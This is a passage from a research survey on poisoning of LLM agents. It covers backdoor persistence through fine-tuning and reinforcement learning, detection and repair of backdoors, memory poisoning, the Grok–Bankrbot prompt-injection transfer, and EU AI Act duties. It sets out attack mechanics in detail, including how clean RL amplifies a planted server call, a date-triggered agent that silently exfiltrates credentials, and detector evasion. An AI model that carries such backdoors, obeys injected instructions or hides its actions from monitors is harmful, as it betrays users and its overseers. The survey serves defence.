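The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the low point would have thought the model was clean.

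The replication shows that whether a planted behaviour survives later training depends on details of how it was planted, which a developer who downloads the model can't see. It doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, which used different models and didn't include pirate answers. The replication's removal methods also used unusually high learning rates and lowered the models' performance on standard tests.

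### Why clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors more than others

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer turns a compromised model into a coding agent. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the planted action uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the model on records of successfully completed tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered cases in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns show results when the attacker had given the backdoor extra training before releasing the model.

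| Model | At release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Extra training: after fine-tuning | Extra training: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a separate test with the trigger placed near the start of the task, the 30B model's rate of planted behaviour rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of only six cases.

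Zhan and colleagues explain survival by looking at one small step of clean training. The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably takes the attacker's action after the trigger. After one step it is roughly

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, clean training erodes it.

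A backdoor should therefore survive better if it starts out strong and its gradient aligns with that of the clean task. When the researchers varied initial strength and held gradient alignment roughly constant, the weakest backdoors had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning, while the strongest had rates of up to 95%. The attacker's extra training increased both strength and alignment. It used the attacker's own clean examples because the attacker had no access to the developer's data.

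The 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, so a developer who compared the backdoored model's score with the original's published score would have noticed a problem.

*Kerkoporta* also found that clean reinforcement learning did little to weaken a backdoor. In its 4B coding agent, the backdoor's success rate was 94.8% after the poisoned fine-tuning and 96.2% after twelve further steps of reinforcement learning. Twelve steps is a short run, but the result is unsurprising, because training neither rewards nor penalises the planted action if its trigger never appears.

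### How clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

The outcome changes when the planted behaviour helps the model earn reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, demonstrated this on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 in November 2026. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker adds examples to the fine-tuning data in which the model forwards the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply in its answer.
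2. After fine-tuning, the model has only a faint tendency to do this. It contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of responses.
3. The developer runs reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest scoring rule.
4. The server returns correct answers, so the few responses that use it score well, and training makes such responses more common.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is

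Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Suppose the model answers a hard question four times. Three answers rely on its own reasoning and are wrong, and one consults the server and is right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The answer that used the server has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.7, and the others have about −0.6. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful answer, including the call to the server. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The attack therefore feeds on questions that the model can't reliably answer alone.

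Use of the server rose to between 40% and 98% on the kind of questions used in training. For Qwen, Lai and colleagues report a rate of zero for the first 144 steps, then a climb to nearly 100% by step 300. The zero is probably rounded, because they also report that answers using the server had a higher advantage from about step 80, which requires some calls by then. A developer who checked the model during those early steps would have seen almost nothing wrong.

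On questions from two datasets left out of training, the abstract gives a range of 13% to 30%. Haiku was well above that range in a version of the attack where the model was meant to use the server only after a trigger. It used the server for about 73% of triggered prompts and about 7% of prompts without the trigger. Qwen used it for about 30% of triggered prompts and none of the others. The triggered version also needed far less poison. On Qwen, about 40 to 45 examples had the same effect as roughly 3,000 in the untriggered version.

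Each call to the server sends the user's question to the attacker. The server can also influence answers that the model writes without contacting it. Lai and colleagues had the server attach a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. Qwen copied the recommendation into its replies, and the reward for the correct answer reinforced both. On 103 new questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server attached insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new coding requests rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers written without the server's help. That share stayed at 2% after the same training in a model that had never seen the poisoned examples.

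Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, which it described as an attempt to get it to advertise. Its safety training didn't stop it from sending questions to the server, an action that looked like ordinary tool use.

The attack works only if the model can reach the attacker's server throughout reinforcement learning, so a training environment without internet access would block it. The questions used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must also overlap. In the experiments, the server also held the right answer to every training and test question, which is plausible for public datasets but not for private work. An attacker's server wouldn't have a company's own purchase records, for example, so an invoice assistant trained on them would gain little by querying it.

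The planted tendency also has to be strong enough initially for later training to amplify it. A second Qwen model, fine-tuned with a lower poison rate of 2%, showed no amplification after the same 600 steps. The threshold is unclear, because the paper elsewhere reports that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data.

Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress planted behaviours that lower the reward, but not those unrelated to it. This fits the results from Zhan and colleagues, since uploading passwords doesn't help an agent fix software.

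### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested whether unlearning a known backdoor would also remove an unknown one. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears.

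All the experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools. The triggers were natural features of a task, such as the user's city, network address or language, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first:

- in about 56% of experiments, it erased the first backdoor;
- in 19%, the first trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's action;
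- in 10%, the first backdoor partly survived;
- in 15%, it persisted.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the first backdoor never persisted, although its trigger sometimes set off the new action. The researchers had trained the models to write a fixed phrase for each type of trigger they recognised, so two triggers of the same type shared a phrase. This may have made them easier to confuse than a real attacker's triggers would be.

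Huang and colleagues then trained the model to unlearn the second backdoor, which removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived. In 35 of the 40 runs they report in detail, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. Training the model to carry on with the user's task worked somewhat more often (21 of 22 runs) than training it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18).

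Attackers can weaken this defence by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one of the original backdoors brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, but the developer would need to know one of the attacker's triggers to do this.

Without this knowledge, the developer can't tell which outcome has occurred. The procedure also temporarily adds a working backdoor. The behaviour it triggers in these experiments could itself be harmful, so nobody should deploy the model between the two steps.

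### Why a model can recognise a trigger after the action has gone

A backdoor has at least two parts, one that detects the trigger and one that turns the detection into an action. Training can break the link between them while leaving the detector intact. Huang and colleagues showed this directly with the refusal method. All three models they checked still flagged the known trigger every time but no longer carried out the harmful action. Because the method rewards exactly that combination, the result shows that training can separate the two parts, but not that it usually does.

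They also examined the internal state of a model whose original backdoor had stopped working. Words connected with the original trigger were still among the outputs its middle layers favoured, but its later layers favoured a normal reply. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar division in models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it.

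A surviving detector does no harm by itself, but later training could reconnect it to the planted behaviour. This may be why the backdoor came back so readily in the pirate experiment, though no study here tests that explanation.

### Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor because they rarely include its trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack in which an agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then sends out credentials alongside its normal tool calls. The agent sent them in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning it in its replies. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect the attack, but it was detectable by monitoring the agent's tool calls, by sampling the model's less likely outputs, or by checking the distribution of its weights.

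People can spot a backdoor in training logs while it is growing, if they look for the right thing. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, on a sample of 409 responses from Haiku's training. It flagged 13, none of which involved the attacker's server. They also used Claude Haiku to audit a sample of responses. After several revisions, its instructions included looking for requests to outside addresses, yet only one of the 22 responses it flagged was a real case. Counting outgoing requests by address would probably have worked better, since one unknown server was receiving a large share of the training questions.

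Other methods examine the finished model. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built tries to reconstruct the trigger in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce memorised poison examples when prompted like this.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
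3. It tests each fragment for signs of a trigger. For instance, the rest of the prompt may have little influence on the model's reply, and the reply may vary less than usual.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

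Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model, without running the suspect model. The method finds the token whose processing has changed most, relative to several clean fine-tuned versions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

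| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's weights, and poison that it has memorised | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
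| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean reference model and a wide range of prompts | Ranks suspicious prompts for a person to read | No yes-or-no verdict |

The scanner would perform worse in practice than in these tests. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious burden for anyone scanning thousands of public models. Its last step also relies on scores designed for repeated text and insecure code, so it could catch an assistant that pays the wrong account only if someone thought to measure that behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

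Bullwinkel and colleagues' extraction step depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method doesn't need memorised text, but some of its prompts must resemble the trigger. They wrote a few groups of such prompts themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

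Khilar tested attackers who knew the detection method. One hid the backdoor by adding a penalty during training. The detector found neither of the two backdoors at any penalty strength, and the attack still worked every time. The detector's 14 successes came from models with fewer than 400 million weights, and Khilar cites earlier work in which another kind of weight analysis went from perfect at 1.5 billion weights to little better than chance at 7 billion. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a similar limit for triggers defined by meaning, such as a future year. Its methods could reconstruct them in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

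A monitor can also watch the model's internal activity. Matsuoka cites simple classifiers that predicted when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, ranking a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Even classifiers whose training examples had nothing to do with the trigger worked. But the tests covered only models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, and an attacker who knows the classifier could train the model to evade it.

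In theory, the chance of detecting a backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that, given a model's weights, there is no cryptographic barrier to reconstructing a trigger it learned from poisoned data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that someone who controls the whole training process can plant backdoors that nobody could detect, even with all the weights, in a large class of simpler networks. A developer therefore has more hope of finding poison that came in through web text than a backdoor that the maker of a downloaded model built into it.

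### Repairing the weights

Unlike a false memory, a backdoor has no readable entry to delete, and its effects may be spread over many weights. When Khilar restored every weight the detector had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, no group of four layers was essential to the backdoor, but the first eight together were. A developer therefore has to choose between broader repairs.

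Further fine-tuning is the removal method that needs the fewest resources. If developers know the trigger, they can train the model to respond normally to it, as Huang and colleagues did to remove their known backdoors. If not, they have to rely on training with other data to weaken the backdoor as a side effect. In the studies above, that effect ranged from a large reduction to none at all. Matsuoka mentions a form of adversarial training that works on the model's internal activity and improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, so a method that removes one backdoor may fail on another.

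Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, undoes everything learned since. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger but must know when the poison entered, which is hard to tell from the model's behaviour. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses but already carried the planted tendency. A developer who went back to it and repeated the same training would probably get the backdoor again. The safe checkpoint is the one before the poisoned fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, every later checkpoint may contain it. A developer who downloaded the model may have no earlier version unless a trusted publisher offers the original.

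Retraining requires knowing which data to leave out, because the same data could produce the same backdoor. A developer who has traced the poison to one fine-tuning dataset can drop that dataset and repeat only the later stages of training, but one who knows only that the poison came from web comments would have to discard or screen all such text. The time required depends on how early the poisoned data entered training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, repeating everything after pretraining would take about nine days, while retraining from scratch would take about eight weeks.

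The developer needs the trigger, or something close enough to set off the backdoor, to check any of these repairs. Without it, a repaired model and a model with a working backdoor can give the same test results. Even with the trigger, one clean result isn't enough if more training will follow, because backdoors in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* disappeared and came back. The developer should repeat the test after the last stage of training, on the version that will be deployed.

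## Comparing the layers by persistence, depth and reversibility

A developer may need weeks to retrain a poisoned model, while an operator can end a compromised session in seconds. The layers also differ in other ways, so slower recovery doesn't by itself make training the most dangerous layer.

| | Current input | Persistent memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to put text where the agent will look | The same, and the agent must save the text | A way into data that a developer will use, or a compromised model that others download |
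| Delay before effect | Usually none once the agent reads the text | Until a related request, often days or weeks | Until the developer has trained and released the model, and any trigger appears |
| Duration | Until the session ends | Until someone removes the entry and its copies | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model |
| People affected | Users of the agents that read the text | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
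| Visibility to an inspector | Readable, though often hidden from people | Readable, but a false entry can look ordinary | No readable entry, and ordinary tests seldom reveal it |
| Means of reversal | End the session and remove the source | Withdraw the entry and whatever the agent built from it, then restore a clean version | Retrain, return to a clean checkpoint or change models |

The last row covers only the agent, not payments it has already made.

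*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) found that an input attack can keep working after the model has lost access to the hostile input. Inputs don't normally have this effect, but an attacker can optimise them for it. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, which saves recomputing them. During a long session, software may drop old material from the context but keep results that the material influenced. Deleting a suspicious item halfway through a session may therefore not be enough, although ending the session should clear the cache as well.

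Poisoned memories last until someone intervenes, because routine maintenance of the memory store seldom removes them. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove hostile instructions. In the attack study *MemPoison*, planted entries still worked after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation in which the system merged, updated and forgot memories. Merging harmed the legitimate memories more than the planted ones, lowering the agent's accuracy in ordinary use from 0.93 to 0.81.

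### Why persistence and depth differ

Persistence is how long an influence lasts after the attacker has stopped acting. Depth is how much it affects how the controller interprets everything else it reads.

A lasting influence can be shallow. Suppose the invoice assistant saves a false account number for a supplier that bills once a year. The entry may stay in memory for eleven months, divert one payment, and never affect how the assistant reads another supplier's invoice. *MemMorph* (2026), a study of attacks on an agent's choice of tools, describes planted records that behave similarly. They did nothing during unrelated tasks, but after the memory had grown 6.7-fold, the attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time on matching tasks.

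A brief influence can still be deep. In the BioShocking attack, a web page persuaded browser agents that they were in a game, which changed how they judged whatever came next, but only for that session.

Influences stored in a model's weights vary in depth. A backdoor that makes an agent pay the wrong account when one reference appears may leave the model's reading of all other text unchanged, whereas training a model to obey instructions in web pages changes how it reads every page.

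The damage can also outlast the influence that caused it. In May 2026 a user of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency. The decoded message ordered a transfer, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. The attack did not depend on memory or training, and it was over once the transfer went through, but the agents could not take the tokens back. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient reportedly sold them soon afterwards, and linked funds were later "returned or converted", so it is unclear how much the owner recovered.

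This trick may no longer work on recent models. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline, along with 95 others. None of the five recent models they tested repeated the transfer, though the older Llama-3.1-8B did. But the same five models still caused harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model, in the replications where the danger came from an untrusted instruction. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, also reports that the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

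Success rates can mislead for a similar reason, since they measure how often an attack works but not how much harm each success does. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) compared ways for an attacker to choose from a fixed set of false memories, measuring harm as a difference in loss between agents with altered and clean memories. Choosing the memories most likely to work raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but increased harm by only 0.013. Choosing for severity increased harm by 0.100 and kept the success rate high.

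### Tallam's governance load

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam combines several of these properties in one score. The framework is about agents that change during use, whether or not anyone is attacking them. It divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights while it is in service. Each layer ℓ has four ratings between 0 and 1:

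- μ, how often the layer changes;
- c, how strongly a change affects behaviour downstream;
- r, how easily someone can reverse a change;
- o, how easily someone can observe it.

The governance load is then

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

The load is high for a layer that changes often, has a strong effect, and is hard to undo or inspect. The 0.05 keeps the result finite when observability is close to zero. For memory, the calculation is

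0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

| Layer | Rate of change | Downstream effect | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

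Tallam chose these ratings for illustration and did not measure them, and the order of the top two layers depends on them. If the weights changed half as often, at 0.10, their load would be 0.45, which is below memory's. In most agents the weights don't change at all between training runs, so their load would be zero and memory's would be the highest.

Poison in a layer with a low load can still do harm. Pretraining scores only 0.07 because it rarely changes, although Tallam gives it the highest possible effect and almost no reversibility. A poisoned corpus needs to enter the model only once. The current input has no score, because the framework treats the task as coming from outside the agent. The formula is therefore a poor guide to where an attacker would do the most damage, though it is more useful for predicting where reviewers are likely to fall behind. Tallam recommends that reviewers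 work at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing, since problems found late may already have spread to other layers.

### Restoring the description and keeping the memories

Tallam also tested whether undoing a visible change restores an agent's earlier behaviour:

1. The agent started with a description of itself as careful, thorough and open about uncertainty.
2. Tallam replaced this with a description that called for quick, decisive answers and few caveats.
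3. The agent then dealt with requests from users who praised speed and confidence, and decided which exchanges to save.
4. Tallam restored the original description and left the memories in place.

A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style and on how well it matched the description in effect at the time.

| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
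|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About 68% of the measured change survived, but anyone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal. The experiment was small. It used five tasks, such as advising on a suspicious payment, and one model family, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the replies and GPT-4.1 judging them.

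It also lacks a comparison with an agent that kept its original description throughout, which would help explain the 68%. Because the users themselves had asked for fast answers with few caveats, such an agent might have saved the same requests and changed just as much. The result shows that memories can keep influencing an agent after someone has corrected its instructions, but not how much the edited description contributed to those memories.

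The May 2026 version of the paper adds a second pilot, which used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks and no judge model. It measured how far the meaning of each reply had moved from an unaltered agent's reply. On average, 78% of the movement remained for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This adds little to the first result, because the memories were 50 fixed questions and answers about software, which would have been the same whatever the agent's description. Adding any text of that length to the context might move the replies as far. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the two explanations and plans a larger study with a condition that clears the memory.

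### Routes from one layer to another

Restoring one layer can fail to remove a change that has already spread to another. An attacker could also use this spread between layers to make a temporary influence persist.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Input saved as memory | Demonstrated in experiments and on commercial products |
| Input recorded during an agent's run, then used for training | Demonstrated in simulated environments |
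| User ratings used for training | Demonstrated with simulated feedback |
| Stored memories or ordinary session logs used for training | Inferred |
| Altered weights changing how the agent treats later inputs | Demonstrated in simulated environments |
| Altered weights changing how the agent judges memories | Inferred |

The route through user ratings needs the least access to a developer's systems. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it appears. This works well only if the model gives each answer some of the time. If it always gave the false answer, a favourable vote would change the model little, and if it never did, the attacker would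 have nothing to vote for.

A few hundred such interactions could make a model repeat invented facts, write insecure code or produce false financial news for other users. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and used models of about 7 billion weights. In their tests with invented facts, the attacker's examples made up 10% of a 2,000-example dataset. The study shows that votes can plant false knowledge, but not how many it would take against a commercial model, because a large developer collects far more feedback and may filter it.

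Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated two connected routes. The teacher's recorded mistakes first altered the student's weights, and the altered student then obeyed the same hidden instruction far more often. Good performance can hide such a change. They took a model whose fine-tuning data was 5% poisoned and gave it three more rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate stayed at 99.6%.

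Ordinary session logs could carry poison into training, but this is only an inference. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) makes it more plausible by showing that a developer can train on unfiltered conversations without widespread damage to the model. A developer might then see little reason to filter them, but the experiment was about improving models and doesn't establish that a planted instruction would survive. Stored memories could also carry poison into training, though this too is an inference. An agent fine-tuned on its own saved procedures would probably learn a poisoned one along with the rest. Tallam describes this feedback between memory and weights in theory but doesn't test it.

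The effect of altered weights on memories is also untested. Recalled memories and web pages both reach the controller as text in its context, so a model trained to obey hostile instructions in one might become less critical of them in the other. Cleaning the memory store would then be a temporary fix, because the agent could save the same falsehood again. An operator who suspected both the model and its memory would do better to replace the model first, and shouldn't use the suspect model to decide which memories to keep.

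### Is deeper influence always worse?

Depth raises the possible damage, but the damage an attacker can expect also depends on how many agents the attack reaches, how often it takes effect, and how soon someone stops it. An invented comparison for the invoice assistant shows how these can outweigh depth:

- Input: an attacker emails 1,000 assistants, and 1% obey once. That gives 10 stolen payments.
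- Memory: the attacker emails the same 1,000 assistants, and 5% save a false account number. Each of the 50 then receives four invoices from that supplier before anyone notices, and pays the attacker on 37.5% of them. That gives 50 × 4 × 0.375 = 75 stolen payments.
- Training: 10,000 assistants use a poisoned model that obeys half the time when it sees the trigger. If the trigger appears once at 20 companies before the developer withdraws the model, the attacker gets 10 payments. If it appears once at every company, the attacker gets 5,000.

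The attack on training is either no worse than the email or by far the worst of the three, depending on the trigger. A common trigger reaches more victims but gives testers more chances to notice it. An attacker can lower that risk by choosing a rare trigger, but then has to get it in front of each victim.

Records of real incidents can't show which layer does the most harm. Wang and colleagues collected 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 72 caused harm outside research and company tests. Sixty-two of the 72 had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. But 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products were prompt injections, so these demonstrations are a poor guide to what has gone wrong so far. The collection left out incidents that could be reproduced only by training a model, so it can't show how common poisoned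 training data are. Investigators may also have missed incidents that began with a false memory, since the memory could have been stored weeks before the harm.

Memory is arguably the more urgent practical risk because an attacker can often reach it with one email or web page, and the attack then has many chances to work. Microsoft found that companies have already tried to plant recommendations in other people's assistants, whereas the poison that researchers have traced in public training data was mostly nonsense meant to annoy AI companies. Each user or organisation may also have its own poisoned memory store, and replacing the model does not clean any of them.

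Memory is easier to repair than weights, but that advantage shrinks with time. *MemAudit* became less effective in heavily poisoned stores because the false entries supported one another. Deleting one entry changed little, and together the entries looked less like anomalies. An operator who checks the store every week will find it much easier to repair than one who doesn't check until a supplier complains.

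The case for training rests on its reach and on how little a user can do about it. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a few base models and data pipelines supply a large part of the industry, so one compromise could spread to thousands of products. Someone who uses such a product can't find or delete the planted behaviour. In the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, that behaviour survived every later stage of training. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because an attacker has good reason to leave a backdoor unused until a valuable target adopts the model.

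The evidence that a complete attack can work is much stronger for memory than for training data. Researchers have planted false memories in commercial assistants through ordinary documents, but no one has publicly shown that training on text an outsider put on the web led a commercial agent to take a harmful action. Memory is therefore the better first priority for a company that runs agents now, particularly if the agents can spend money or send data without approval. For a developer whose model will serve millions of people, even a small chance of a working backdoor could justify spending more to protect training data, since customers have no practical way to repair the model themselves.

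## Legal duties that apply to each layer

The company that runs the invoice assistant can't inspect the model's training data, and the model's developer usually can't see what the assistant has saved. Which of them must act against poisoning depends mainly on what the assistant does, whose data it holds and who supplies each part.

### What the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates models and systems separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another firm's model involves both a regulated model and a regulated system, often with a different firm responsible for each. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

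*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

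*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most of the Act's duties apply to an agent only if it is high-risk. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include processing invoices, although Nannini and colleagues note that it does include assessing creditworthiness. Articles 10 and 15 would therefore not apply to the invoice assistant, even after 2027, unless the company also used it to decide, for example, which individual customers may buy on credit.

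### Training data and attacks: Articles 10 and 15

Article 10 sets quality rules for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider (the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it) must track the data's origin, cleaning and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These rules encourage good provenance records but don't mention attackers.

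A provider that buys its model has usually never seen the pretraining corpus. The amended Article 25 addresses this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Authorities can fine them if they don't. It is unclear how much a model developer would have to disclose about its corpus under such an agreement.

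Article 15 addresses attacks directly. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data set;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training, such as a downloaded model with a backdoor;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err, which would plausibly include an instruction hidden in a PDF.

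A separate paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider could comply and still suffer a successful attack. But the words "respond to" and "resolve" suggest that the provider needs a way to repair the system in addition to filtering.

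### Is a saved memory covered?

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and its definitions don't mention memory. An account number saved in an agent's memory doesn't change those parameters, so Article 10 doesn't cover it unless a developer later trains a model on the agent's memories.

Input data are data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, from which it produces an output. There is a fairly good case that memory counts as input data when the agent recalls it, because the saved account number then affects the agent's next action. The definition does not require the data to be new or to come from outside the system.

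Article 15's paragraph on security also begins with a general duty to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The named attacks are examples under that duty, so memory poisoning isn't excluded just because it isn't listed.

One argument on the other side is that the agent's own model often writes the saved entry, so the text that later misleads the agent may not be an input the attacker designed. The controller also may not be making a mistake in the ordinary sense, because it correctly applies a false fact. The word "unauthorised" fits awkwardly when the attacker emails an address that invites messages, or when a user clicks a button that plants a recommendation.

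An attack through memory has features of both paragraphs. The feedback-loop paragraph fits the mechanism well, because an agent's output becomes a memory that shapes its later work. Nannini and colleagues count accumulating memory as part of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system, which supports the argument that such an agent continues to learn. But the paragraph is about biased outputs, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a problem that can arise without an attacker.

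The general security duty is probably best read as covering the memory store, and a recalled entry as input data. Article 26 makes deployers, the organisations using high-risk systems, responsible for the relevance of input data they control. On this reading, a company that manages its agent's memory would share responsibility for keeping it sound.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance specifically about agents from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address only whether a system is high-risk. They aren't binding, and they leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

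### When a change after release needs a new assessment

Before selling or using a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces this concept to older EU product law. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that if another firm makes such a change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

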